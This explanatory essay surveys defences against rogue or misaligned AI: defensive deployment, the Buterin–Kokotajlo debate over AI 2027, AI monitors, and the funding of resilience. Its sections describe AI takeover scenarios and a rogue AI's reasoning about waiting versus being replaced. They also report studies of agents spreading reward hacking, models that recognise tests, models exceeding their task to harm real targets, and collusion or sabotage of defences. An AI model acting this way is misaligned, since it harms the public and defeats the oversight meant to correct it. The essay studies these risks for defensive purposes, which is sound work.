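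Adopting AI can weaken a fallback without anyone noticing. A water company that lets AI schedule its pumps may still have the manual controls ten years later, but the people who understood them may have retired. To keep that skill, the company would have to practice running the pumps by hand, perhaps one day every few months. Practice costs money and brings no benefit in a normal year, so managers will be tempted to stop. Efficient businesses try to do without spare stocks and workers for the same reason.

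### Would a dangerous system wait?

A serious objection to relying on response is that a sufficiently capable AI system might behave well until it was sure that no response could stop it. Circuit breakers and emergency committees would then be ready for other incidents but not for the worst one. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so good behavior in tests is limited evidence of what a system would do with more power.

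But waiting would also be risky for the system. Suppose it has a 20% chance of taking control today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but its developer has a 10% chance of replacing it each month. It has only a 28% chance of lasting the year, so waiting would reduce its chance of success to about 17%. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly suggests that a system facing replacement might take significant risks. Fast development strengthens this argument by making replacement more frequent. The argument fails if the system expects its successor to have the same goals, or doesn't care whether it is replaced.

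Less capable systems are also likely to fail first, and visibly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of life as companies add AI agents to already complicated systems. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable when the parts of a system interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Stix and colleagues think some small deviations may warn of larger losses of control. The 2026 incidents gave such warnings, since the agents ignored limits openly enough for investigators to reconstruct much of what happened.

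Visible failures will help only if people fix the underlying cause. If developers just train away the behavior they can see, the systems' remaining problems may be harder to notice. After a long series of minor incidents, people could also come to assume that every incident will be minor. And if AI systems improve very quickly, there may be little time between the first one that fails visibly and the first one that could hide its intentions.

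The objection is weaker against measures that do not depend on catching the system early. A physical off switch at a power station works whether or not anyone foresaw the danger, as long as people can still reach it. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that stopping a superintelligent system when it tries to do harm would also protect against a company or government using an obedient one to seize power. Nobody has shown that a system much more capable than people can be stopped this way, and Vermeer's assessment gives little reason to expect it once such a system has spread.

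## Can aligned AI systems defend against rogue ones?

Vermeer thought AI tools for hunting down a rogue AI were more likely to work than nuclear explosions or an internet shutdown, but he was considering tools that people would release during an emergency. Such tools might work better if they were already in wide use when the rogue AI appeared.

### Karnofsky's race through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for this in 2022. He asked what a careful company should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI. If it rushes, its own system might cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, a less careful company may get there first. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners.

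Part of his answer is defensive deployment. The company holds its system back until it is confident that the system won't cause a catastrophe, then deploys it quickly so that the world is ready when more dangerous systems arrive. The safe systems would find and fix software flaws, help researchers align the next generation of AI, and watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. Rival companies could even agree to let each other's AI check their work for signs of danger.

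Ordinary competition would help too. A rogue AI that needed money might try to earn it by writing software. It could earn a lot if no other system had its skills, but much less if businesses already had safe systems that were just as good.

The plan has several requirements:

- **A lead:** careful developers need systems at least roughly as capable as the dangerous ones, and they need them first.
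- **Trustworthy systems:** the defenders must be aligned, and people must have good grounds for believing it.
- **Permission to act:** hospitals, companies and governments must give the defenders access and authority.
- **Time to spread:** the defenses must reach the places that a rogue AI would attack.

Karnofsky imagined a company with six months to two years before anyone else could deploy a comparable system. Suppose the lead is six months, making the system safe takes two of them, and getting it into most hospitals and power companies takes another year. The world is then exposed for eight months:

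exposed time = safety work + rollout − lead = 2 + 12 − 6 = 8 months

A six-month lead would be longer than the four-month lead closed models have held over open-weight ones in 2026. Karnofsky found the situation nerve-wracking even if making a system safe took only 10% more effort, because so many developers might skip the extra work. If careful developers could not contain the others, he thought governments might have to suppress dangerous projects, with military threats or cyberattacks if necessary.

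### Why a good AI might still lose

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that good systems would be enough. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. An AI-generated abstract of his *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) lists four problems.

Attack may be easier than defense. If releasing a disease costs far less than protecting everyone from it, an aligned AI could be as clever as a rogue one and still lose.

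People may also not trust an aligned AI enough to let it defend them. A power company would be wise to refuse an unfamiliar AI full control of the grid, since a rogue AI would request the same access, but this caution would also keep out an aligned defender.

The third problem is that defenders need computers and money that their owners would often rather use for something else. A company that can rent its AI to customers has little commercial reason to use half its chips to search for threats to strangers.

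Finally, the world may need to stop people from creating bad AGIs. If an AGI could do irreversible harm soon after someone switched it on, a defender that waited for an attack would be too late. To act earlier, it would have to interfere with people who had not yet harmed anyone.

According to the abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and societal resilience are unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme, and the abstract describes all of them as unlikely to happen: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct or switch off, or building an enormous defense system after a catastrophe has changed public opinion.

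If a person has to approve every move, an AI defender may be too slow to stop an attack that takes minutes. If it can act alone, people depend entirely on it being aligned. People can partly avoid this choice by agreeing beforehand on some actions it can take alone. For example, a hospital could let its AI disconnect any computer that starts copying patient records in bulk, but require a doctor's approval before it touches the equipment in intensive care. This would work less well against an attack nobody had imagined.

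### A defender that has to obey the law

In 2025, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin examined a related weakness, which is that an aligned AI acts for people and organizations that have to obey the law, while a rogue AI can break into servers to copy itself and steal money to hire people. An AI defending a hospital can disconnect the hospital's own machines, but it can't lawfully break into a stranger's computer abroad to delete the system attacking from there.

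Barten and Martin think a defender could take the legal form of a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service or a sovereign. If a rogue AI's owner did not consent, perhaps only a police system could stop it, and only if the AI had broken a local law. Some owners would refuse because they might want their AI to take over. If an AI could gain power without breaking any law, nobody would have the right to stop it. Governments could give defenders more freedom, but those powers would also be dangerous.

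The law also helps defenders. They can openly raise money, hire staff, ask companies for information and work with the authorities, while a rogue AI has to hide or deceive people. Barten and Martin do not claim to know which side gains more.

They also state what they call the single domain theorem, that the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in just one domain and winning there is enough to take over the world. For example, excellent defenses against disease would not stop a rogue AI that escaped, persuaded someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction, and threatened to use the weapon unless people obeyed.

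The theorem is true almost by definition, so the important question is which domains are sufficient. Suppose there are five, and the defense in each has an independent 90% chance of holding. If the attacker needs to win in only one, people have a 59% chance of surviving (0.9^5). If it needs to win in two, they have a 92% chance. Ensuring that no single failure is fatal, for instance by keeping weapons off computer networks, may therefore help a great deal even if none of the individual defenses improves.

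Barten and Martin use a fictional AI called LogiCore-7 to show how layers of defense can work together. LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests, goes into service and hides copies of itself in other companies' systems. Security software and a separate monitoring program notice odd patterns, another AI helps officials make sense of them, and people contain LogiCore-7 in time. The story shows how such a defense would work, but not how likely it is to succeed. Barten and Martin conclude that the balance between attack and defense remains uncertain, and that rogue AI could threaten human survival even if researchers had solved the technical problem of alignment.

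### Buterin against *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*. In one of its endings, an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, race to build superintelligence, and both end up with misaligned systems. An AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill most of the survivors.

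In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts superhuman AI for the sake of argument but objects that only one side seems to benefit from it. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI cures cancer and aging by 2029, yet people face a rogue AI's attack in 2030 with roughly today's defenses. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors.

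Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered him point by point on the forum LessWrong, where other researchers joined in.

**Disease.** Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold, so someone with measles who would have infected 12 people would infect fewer than one on average. Constant genetic sequencing would also make it hard for a disease to spread unnoticed. The individual figures are guesses, and the reduction would be much smaller if many people lacked the protections.

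Buterin doesn't expect people to come through such a war unharmed, and he concedes that these defenses would not cover mirror life or mosquito-sized drones. He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could deter an already powerful AI with a lot to lose. Deterrence would work less well on an AI that expected its developer to replace it soon.

Kokotajlo agrees that good preparation could defeat any particular plan, including this one. But he expects a superintelligent attacker to think of a plan the defenders have missed, or to undermine their preparations. He also doubts that defenders six months behind could keep up. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, thinks a six-month gap is manageable, because the attacker would need years to build factories and take over the physical world.

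**Hacking.** Buterin again relies on developers using AI to find flaws in software before release. Some flaws would remain because human intentions are complicated, but he does not expect any in the basic systems that keep people alive. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be weaker than the scenario assumes.

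Kokotajlo argued that secure computers are not enough. Even if no AI could hack France's power grid, France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. Lukas Finnveden suggested that a military could use AI from several companies so that no single system controlled all its units. He was not confident that this would work, because all the systems might be misaligned.

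**Persuasion.** A superintelligent AI might convince people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin wants everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. An app in Taiwan already checks messages for scams and rumors. Since universal adoption would take too long, he would start with politicians, civil servants and key people at companies.

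Kokotajlo replies that nobody in the scenario learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain mistakenly believes it has. DeepCent's AI might be strong enough to compete, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would be foolish to trust it.

### Where they disagree

Buterin says his defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without being puppets of the leading AI, the AI must be unable to hack all their defenses at once, and it must not control what everyone reads and hears. Kokotajlo doubts that these conditions would hold, mostly because of what he expects to happen before any attack:

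| Question | Buterin | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| How far behind is the next-best AI? | Close enough to build defenses | Perhaps six months, which is probably too far |
| Is any rival AI aligned? | People can have AI that is loyal to them | Probably not, if developers have been racing |
| Who builds the defenses? | Many companies, cities and countries | Mostly the leading AI and its partners, which can sabotage them |
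| What counts as success? | A good chance that an attack partly fails | People also win any war that follows |

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence backed by a capable company could deploy countermeasures quickly enough. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would still need to have an aligned AI. He expects the extra work of alignment would set a company back by more than three months, so the careful companies would fall too far behind.

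The risk of sabotage is harder to resolve. Abram Demski, another researcher, pointed out that if all the best AIs were working together, they could decline to invent the defenses that would stop them, or invent bad ones. Davidson proposed that a company test for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing them with a list from human experts. If the AI kept missing good ideas, that would be a warning. Kokotajlo thinks a clever AI could run many impressive projects while leaving out the few that mattered, and its owners would never agree on whether the gaps were suspicious. But he conceded that things would be different if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted strong defenses.

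Several misaligned AIs might not keep one another in check. Finnveden thinks they could join forces against humanity and share the gains. Davidson replies that any one of them could report the others in return for a reward, and that people can make credible promises through courts and contracts, while AIs plotting a coup would find it harder to make such promises to one another. Finnveden doubts that people would offer a large enough reward, or that they could work out which AI was telling the truth.

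Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on more than the table suggests. Both think that slower AI progress would help defenses, that blanket opposition to open-source AI is risky, and that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward. They mainly disagree about whether people will have an aligned AI of comparable ability when they need it. Events in 2026 so far offer some support for each view. Several companies have highly capable models, as Buterin's plan requires. But models from more than one company have broken into real systems during tests, so having several developers does not guarantee that any of their models will be reliable.

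### Using AI to watch AI

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, is fairly optimistic about relying on AI systems that are not perfectly aligned. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment," meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model may cheat at its task or break rules to finish it, but it doesn't pretend to work while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

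If that is right, people can have one model monitor another. The monitor may make mistakes, but it won't collude with the model it is watching, so better instructions and more monitors should catch more problems. The monitor could even be the stronger model. Barak accepts that more capable models may start scheming, and he wants developers to look for it throughout training, before a model gets good at hiding it.

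AI monitors can already do work that people could not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of the company's 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year and reading one transcript every five minutes would need almost 400 years to review them all. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but this result can't show how many unknown incidents Claude missed.

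### Cheating that spreads

A defense on this scale would use many agents working together, and agents may behave differently in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

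In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic system usually labeled each piece of work as accepted or rejected. These results come from several experiments with the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
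| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The last row is especially worrying for anyone who plans to use AI reviewers. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who then saw the cheat copied it, perhaps because the record still showed them a method that worked. In another experiment, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

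Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. One agent in each network was a planted cheater, and no work carried a label. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated was only 12% after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label.

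A team of agents might be patching a hospital's computers when one of them finds a way to make a computer falsely report that it has the patch, and the automatic check accepts the report. If the other agents can see this, they may copy it, and the hospital may soon have hundreds of unprotected computers that its records list as safe. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting honest agents' warnings to the team before that point. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

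These agents were taking shortcuts on impossible programming tasks, which is very different from helping a rogue AI attack people. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and about 80% of the agents used the same model. In the large networks, no agent cheated on a second problem. Not every model has this problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the safest model may depend on the task.

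### Nobody's job

Agents in a team can also fail without copying anyone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same work to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write software to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because treating just enough of the sick patients to reach 95%, and nobody else, would have cost about $1,445 per patient.

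Teams using Claude Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

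The programmers in the sepsis teams mostly kept to their own parts of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, less likely to notice that it was missing sick patients, and less likely to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Statistically, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, though the link was much weaker on the news task.

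Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Group chats helped some teams but not others. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the whole system's safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with the power to change any agent's code. This brought most teams close to the performance of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and no adversary tried to exploit the gaps between the agents.

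In a real attack, many of the defenders would also work for different owners. The hospital's AI would try to keep patient records available, while its cloud provider's AI might try to shut down the server that held them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each agent served a different user with a single agent that served everyone. The teams did worse in every setting, even when their agents could talk to one another. In a personal assistant setting, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often. The agents in the teams stalled, overrode one another's actions and made things up. Having many independent defenders may make a takeover harder but could also make an ordinary emergency harder to manage.

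### When a system knows it may be in a test

People will want to test an AI before giving it control over their defenses, but a system that recognizes tests may behave better during them than in use. Monitoring the system in use may not catch what the tests miss. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

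There is some evidence that models already act on the suspicion that they are being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained signs that test awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

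Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that a defensive system is trustworthy. A trustworthy system always passes their test, and an untrustworthy one passes 10% of the time. If the system passes, they can be about 98% confident in it. But if untrustworthy systems recognize the test and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises people's confidence only from 80% to about 82%, even if the system is in fact trustworthy.

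Mistaking the real world for a test is just as dangerous. In a UK AI Security Institute test with live internet access, testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond that task in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

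Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in a simulation. The model often gave bad reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. A monitor that read such a model's reasoning might accept the claim that everything was simulated and let the attack continue.

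A defensive AI with the same habit could do serious damage while trying to help. It might mistake a real hospital network for part of an exercise and shut it down to stop an intruder. For now, it seems safer to give AI defenders work that people can check and undo, such as searching transcripts or proposing patches, than to let them disconnect critical systems on their own. Nobody has yet shown how a team of AI defenders would perform against a capable rogue AI, and the experiments so far mainly suggest what could go wrong.

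### A defender that is too strong

A defense that could stop every rogue AI in the world could probably stop anyone else too, because it would need to be able to monitor other people's computers and switch them off. Whoever controlled it would have extraordinary power, and if it was misaligned, every other system might be too weak to resist it.

Buterin would therefore rather "armor the sheep", meaning protect people directly, than hunt down threats. Better software and cleaner air protect people without giving anyone power over them, whereas a worldwide system for finding and destroying dangerous AI would be an attractive target for takeover. He is especially worried that a dominant AI would become closely tied to the military, which could make it harder to align.

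Kokotajlo also prefers armor where it works, but he points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor is impractical. He thinks the most powerful AIs must be aligned, even if weaker ones are not. He would put AGI development under international control, which he compares to the UN Security Council. He considers this much less dangerous than control by a single AI or company.

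Alignment would not prevent people from misusing such power. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that the first AGIs will probably follow the orders of whoever runs them. It predicts that the first groups to control one will probably try to stop all their rivals before self-improving AGI spreads, even if the attempt is risky. They might sincerely see this as defense, but their rivals would see it as an attack and might strike first.

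Developers could build AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. Barak thinks such refusals are worth having but would fail as the main defense. An AI working on a classified project may see too little of the outside world to know whether it is helping with a coup, and he doesn't want AI systems deciding for themselves when to leak secrets. He would give powerful AI to the institutions that oversee governments, including legislatures, courts and the press. An AI inspector could read every document in a secret program and have its memory erased afterward, which is impossible with a human.

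Barak also suggests that defenders could have the advantage in many areas if they had far more computing power than attackers. But a government that gave its security services most of the country's chips might become more dangerous to its citizens, even if it was better protected from rogue AI. To address this, Barak proposes limiting restrictions to specific, measurable risks and spreading access to AI widely enough that no small group has a decisive advantage.

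How much authority a defensive AI needs depends on its job. An AI that guards one hospital's network needs only about as much as the hospital's technicians, and the hospital can replace it with another company's product if it performs badly. An AI that hunts for rogue systems across the world would need the right to enter computers in nearly every country. No existing institution could grant that right, and revoking it might be impossible.

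## Who decides which defenses are built, and who pays?

Air filters and software repairs don't require such sweeping authority, but someone has to pay for them. Suppose a network for detecting new diseases in sewage would cost $50 million a year, and its early warnings would be worth $400,000 a year to each of 500 cities. The network would be worth $200 million a year in total, four times its cost, but no city would pay for it alone because each would get only $400,000 of that benefit.

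The cities could split the bill, and each would pay $100,000 and come out $300,000 ahead. But a city that refused to pay would still hear about any outbreak the others detected, and would save its $100,000. If too many mayors reason this way, nobody builds the network. A private company would also struggle to fund it, because it can't sell a warning that everyone will hear on the news.

Resilience is a public good, meaning that it is hard to keep people from benefiting and one person's benefit leaves just as much for everyone else. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* cites the *International AI Safety Report* as finding that each organization tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits spread so widely.

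Many defenses fall between public goods and ordinary purchases. A hospital's backups mainly protect that hospital, so it has good reason to buy them. But suppose a $2 million security upgrade would save the hospital $1.5 million in expected losses, and save its patients and neighboring hospitals another $1 million. The upgrade would save $500,000 more than it cost, but the hospital would lose $500,000 by buying it. A subsidy of a little over $500,000 would change the hospital's decision, as would a law that made it pay for the losses to its patients and neighboring hospitals.

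### A rule for choosing technologies

Funders also need a way to choose which defenses to build. In *d/acc*, which stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, Vitalik Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, as long as they don't give more power to a central authority. He applies this to physical safety, disease, computer security and the spread of information.

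Buterin explains the idea by considering what happens without each of its parts. People who spread powerful technology widely without favoring defense may prevent a dictatorship, but they leave everyone open to attack, and sooner or later someone may offer protection and take over. People who favor defense but accept central control have to trust a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. He cites COVID-19, when he says the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. People who try to slow technology in general give up its benefits and risk falling behind anyone who cheats.

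Decentralization is partly a safety measure. Buterin also thinks free societies do best when defense is easy, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a strong ruler. He wants defenses that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge."

Far-ultraviolet lamps fit the rule well, but other tools are harder to sort:

| Technology | Use in defense | Use in attack | Effect on power |
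|---|---|---|---|
| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Kill germs in indoor air | Almost none | Any building owner can install them |
| Sequencing of sewage | Warns of new diseases | Attackers could exploit what it misses | Small, if the results are public |
| AI that finds software flaws | Lets programmers fix them | Lets criminals break into unpatched systems | Depends on who has access |
| AI that hunts rogue systems | Finds and deletes their copies | Could break into anyone's computer | Gives its operator great power |

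Buterin looks for tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first and defenders later, so a tool that fails Buterin's test one year could pass it a few years later.

It also matters who gets a tool first. Anthropic tried to favor defense by giving its flaw-finding model to selected organizations first, but this meant that one company decided who deserved protection. Such a release may serve defense, but it conflicts with decentralization, and d/acc includes both aims without a rule for weighing them against each other. Openness can cause a similar conflict. If a disease-monitoring project published every gap in its system, other scientists could help close the gaps, but an attacker could exploit them.

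### How d/acc's supporters raise money

Decentralization makes the funding problem worse, because it is harder to charge for software that anyone can copy and run than for a product that a company controls. Buterin has therefore spent years working on ways to fund public goods without a central planner.

One is quadratic funding, which the crowdfunding program Gitcoin Grants uses. A pool of money tops up small donations so that a project receives:

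total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000. If one person gives $100, it gets only $100. A project with many small donors gets more money because it probably benefits many people. The pool is limited, so organizers scale the amounts down. They also have to check identities, or one person with 100 fake accounts could turn $100 into $10,000.

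Buterin concedes that quadratic funding quickly becomes a popularity contest. Apps that people see every day attract donations, while a small program that thousands of other programs depend on may get nothing. This is a serious weakness for cybersecurity, where overworked volunteers maintain much of the software that needs repair.

Retroactive funding pays for work after it has proved useful. The blockchain project Optimism has a small group of experts judge the work, which reduces the influence of popularity but increases that of personal connections. Retroactive funding is also hard to apply to defenses against catastrophes. If nobody releases an engineered virus, the judges can't easily tell which defense deserves the credit.

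In deep funding, Buterin's latest attempt, jurors compare only two projects at a time and estimate how much more one contributed to a given result. This is meant to be easier than putting a value on a large benefit. In a well-known study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000 of them, which suggests that people are bad at such valuations. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors have no time to make, and the models that best match the jurors get the most weight in the final answer.

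These methods have mostly supported software and cryptocurrency projects. They may be a good way to divide a budget, but someone still has to supply the money. A national stockpile of respirators, for example, would cost over a billion dollars.

Buterin also suggests using liability to make companies pay for their own defenses. If an AI hijacked equipment and used it to do catastrophic harm, the owner or operator could be liable. In the earlier example, the hospital would then have to count its neighbors' $1 million in losses, and the upgrade would be worth buying. But this rule would punish the victim of a break-in, and a hospital that can't afford a $2 million upgrade probably can't afford the damages either. It seems better suited to cloud companies and large laboratories.

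### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

The richest potential funder of AI resilience is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to additional shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This made it the largest charity in the United States by assets.

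The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, but it has not said how it will divide the money or when it will spend it. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) dates that promise to March 24. The $1 billion also covers jobs and community programs, and only part of it counts toward the $25 billion. Even if all of it counted, fulfilling the pledge at $1 billion a year would take 25 years.

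Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads the resilience program. In his essay on resilience, he wrote that the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The last of these has little to do with catastrophic risk, so the amount for catastrophic risk may be well below $130 million.

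By December, the OpenAI Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants across all its programs over eight months and had paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of New York Times reporting. It gave about $41 million in all of 2025.

The resilience money is much harder to trace. In early November, none of the ten latest items on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced resilience grants. The disease program has been more open. It announced $100 million in grants in April, and in September *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets and named some recipients. The paper justified the grants with the public-goods argument that no single institution may have enough reason to pay for data that everyone can use.

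One resilience grant is public because the recipient announced it. SecureBio is getting $17.2 million for its work on detecting new pathogens, equal to about 13% of the $130 million. Over a year, it plans to:

- cut the time from taking a sample to getting a usable result from 14 days to three;
- read an average of 80 billion pairs of genetic sequences a week;
- collect nasal swabs in three more cities; and
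- test whether its methods miss any class of virus, with outside consultants looking for gaps.

If infections double every week, an outbreak found 11 days sooner will have infected about a third as many people by the time it is found. SecureBio says a system large enough to protect a whole country would need much more money. It hopes the project will show governments and other funders what such a system would cost and what it could do.

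Separately from the Foundation, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidized security models, training and support to organizations that run essential services. This could help small hospitals and water companies a great deal. But much of it is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so it may cost the company far less than $1 billion and could make the recipients more dependent on OpenAI.

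### Should a developer's foundation pay?

OpenAI helps create some of the dangers that its Foundation is paying to reduce. Many people would say OpenAI should therefore pay, just as a factory should pay to clean up a river it polluted. If OpenAI stopped developing AI, other developers would continue, and people would still need the defenses.

Letting the polluter decide what to clean up is harder to defend. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the two exceptions is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September. The Foundation's wealth also depends on the company's success. A 10% fall in the value of its holdings would cost it almost $17 billion, two-thirds of its $25 billion pledge. That gives it a reason to favor defenses that make OpenAI's products safer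 to sell over groups that want to restrict those products. No public evidence shows that it has made a grant decision for this reason, but outsiders can't check because so few of its resilience grants are public.

Grants could also make critics more cautious. SecureBio monitors diseases and also tests OpenAI's models for biological risks. It says that the grant can pay only for disease detection, that its two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and that the money doesn't limit what anyone there may publish. These sensible precautions make it harder for the donor to apply pressure, but they can't remove the temptation to stay on good terms with a large donor.

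Better defenses might also encourage developers to take more risks. If new defenses cut the expected damage from each dangerous release by 20%, but developers respond by making 25% more such releases, the total expected damage stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Today's defenses are probably too limited to reassure developers that much, and fear of lawsuits and bad publicity also restrains them. The political effect may be larger. A company can point to its foundation's grants when lawmakers propose new rules, and *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* notes that technology companies have already used talk of resilience to argue against regulation.

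Turning down the money would leave people less safe. It would be better to have different groups pay for the defenses and choose them. For example, a government could tax the largest AI developers and have an independent body choose the projects. Until then, the Foundation could publish every grant, appoint more directors with no ties to the company, and fund some work that the company would not want funded.

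### Why governments spend too little

Public goods are usually a job for governments, which can make all 500 cities contribute. But they often spend far more after a disaster than before it. The United States entered the COVID-19 pandemic with far too few respirators, then spent billions of dollars on vaccines and treatments. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments will rely on restricting AI and neglect to prepare.

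Elections also discourage governments from paying for defenses in advance. In a 2009 study of US presidential elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. If a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, a president who buys respirators has only about an 8% chance of needing them within a four-year term, and opponents can call the purchase a waste if the respirators go unused.

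Some of the benefits also go abroad. If one country pays to repair widely used software, every other country gets the repair for free. Governments are therefore tempted, like the mayors, to let others pay, and no higher authority can make them contribute.

Private donors have covered some of the gap. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded several projects. Its grants include $754,525 for a University of Pretoria study of far-ultraviolet light and two to SecureBio that total $7.4 million. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is more than twice that total. Small projects can grow quickly with this money, but they can also collapse if one donor loses interest or its shares fall in value.

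### Resilience as a national advantage

Governments might spend more on resilience if they thought it would help them compete. In his RAND paper, Jackson argues that the first country to build very advanced AI may not gain the most from it. The gain that matters is the total benefit over many years, minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that starts later but handles these problems better could therefore gain more.

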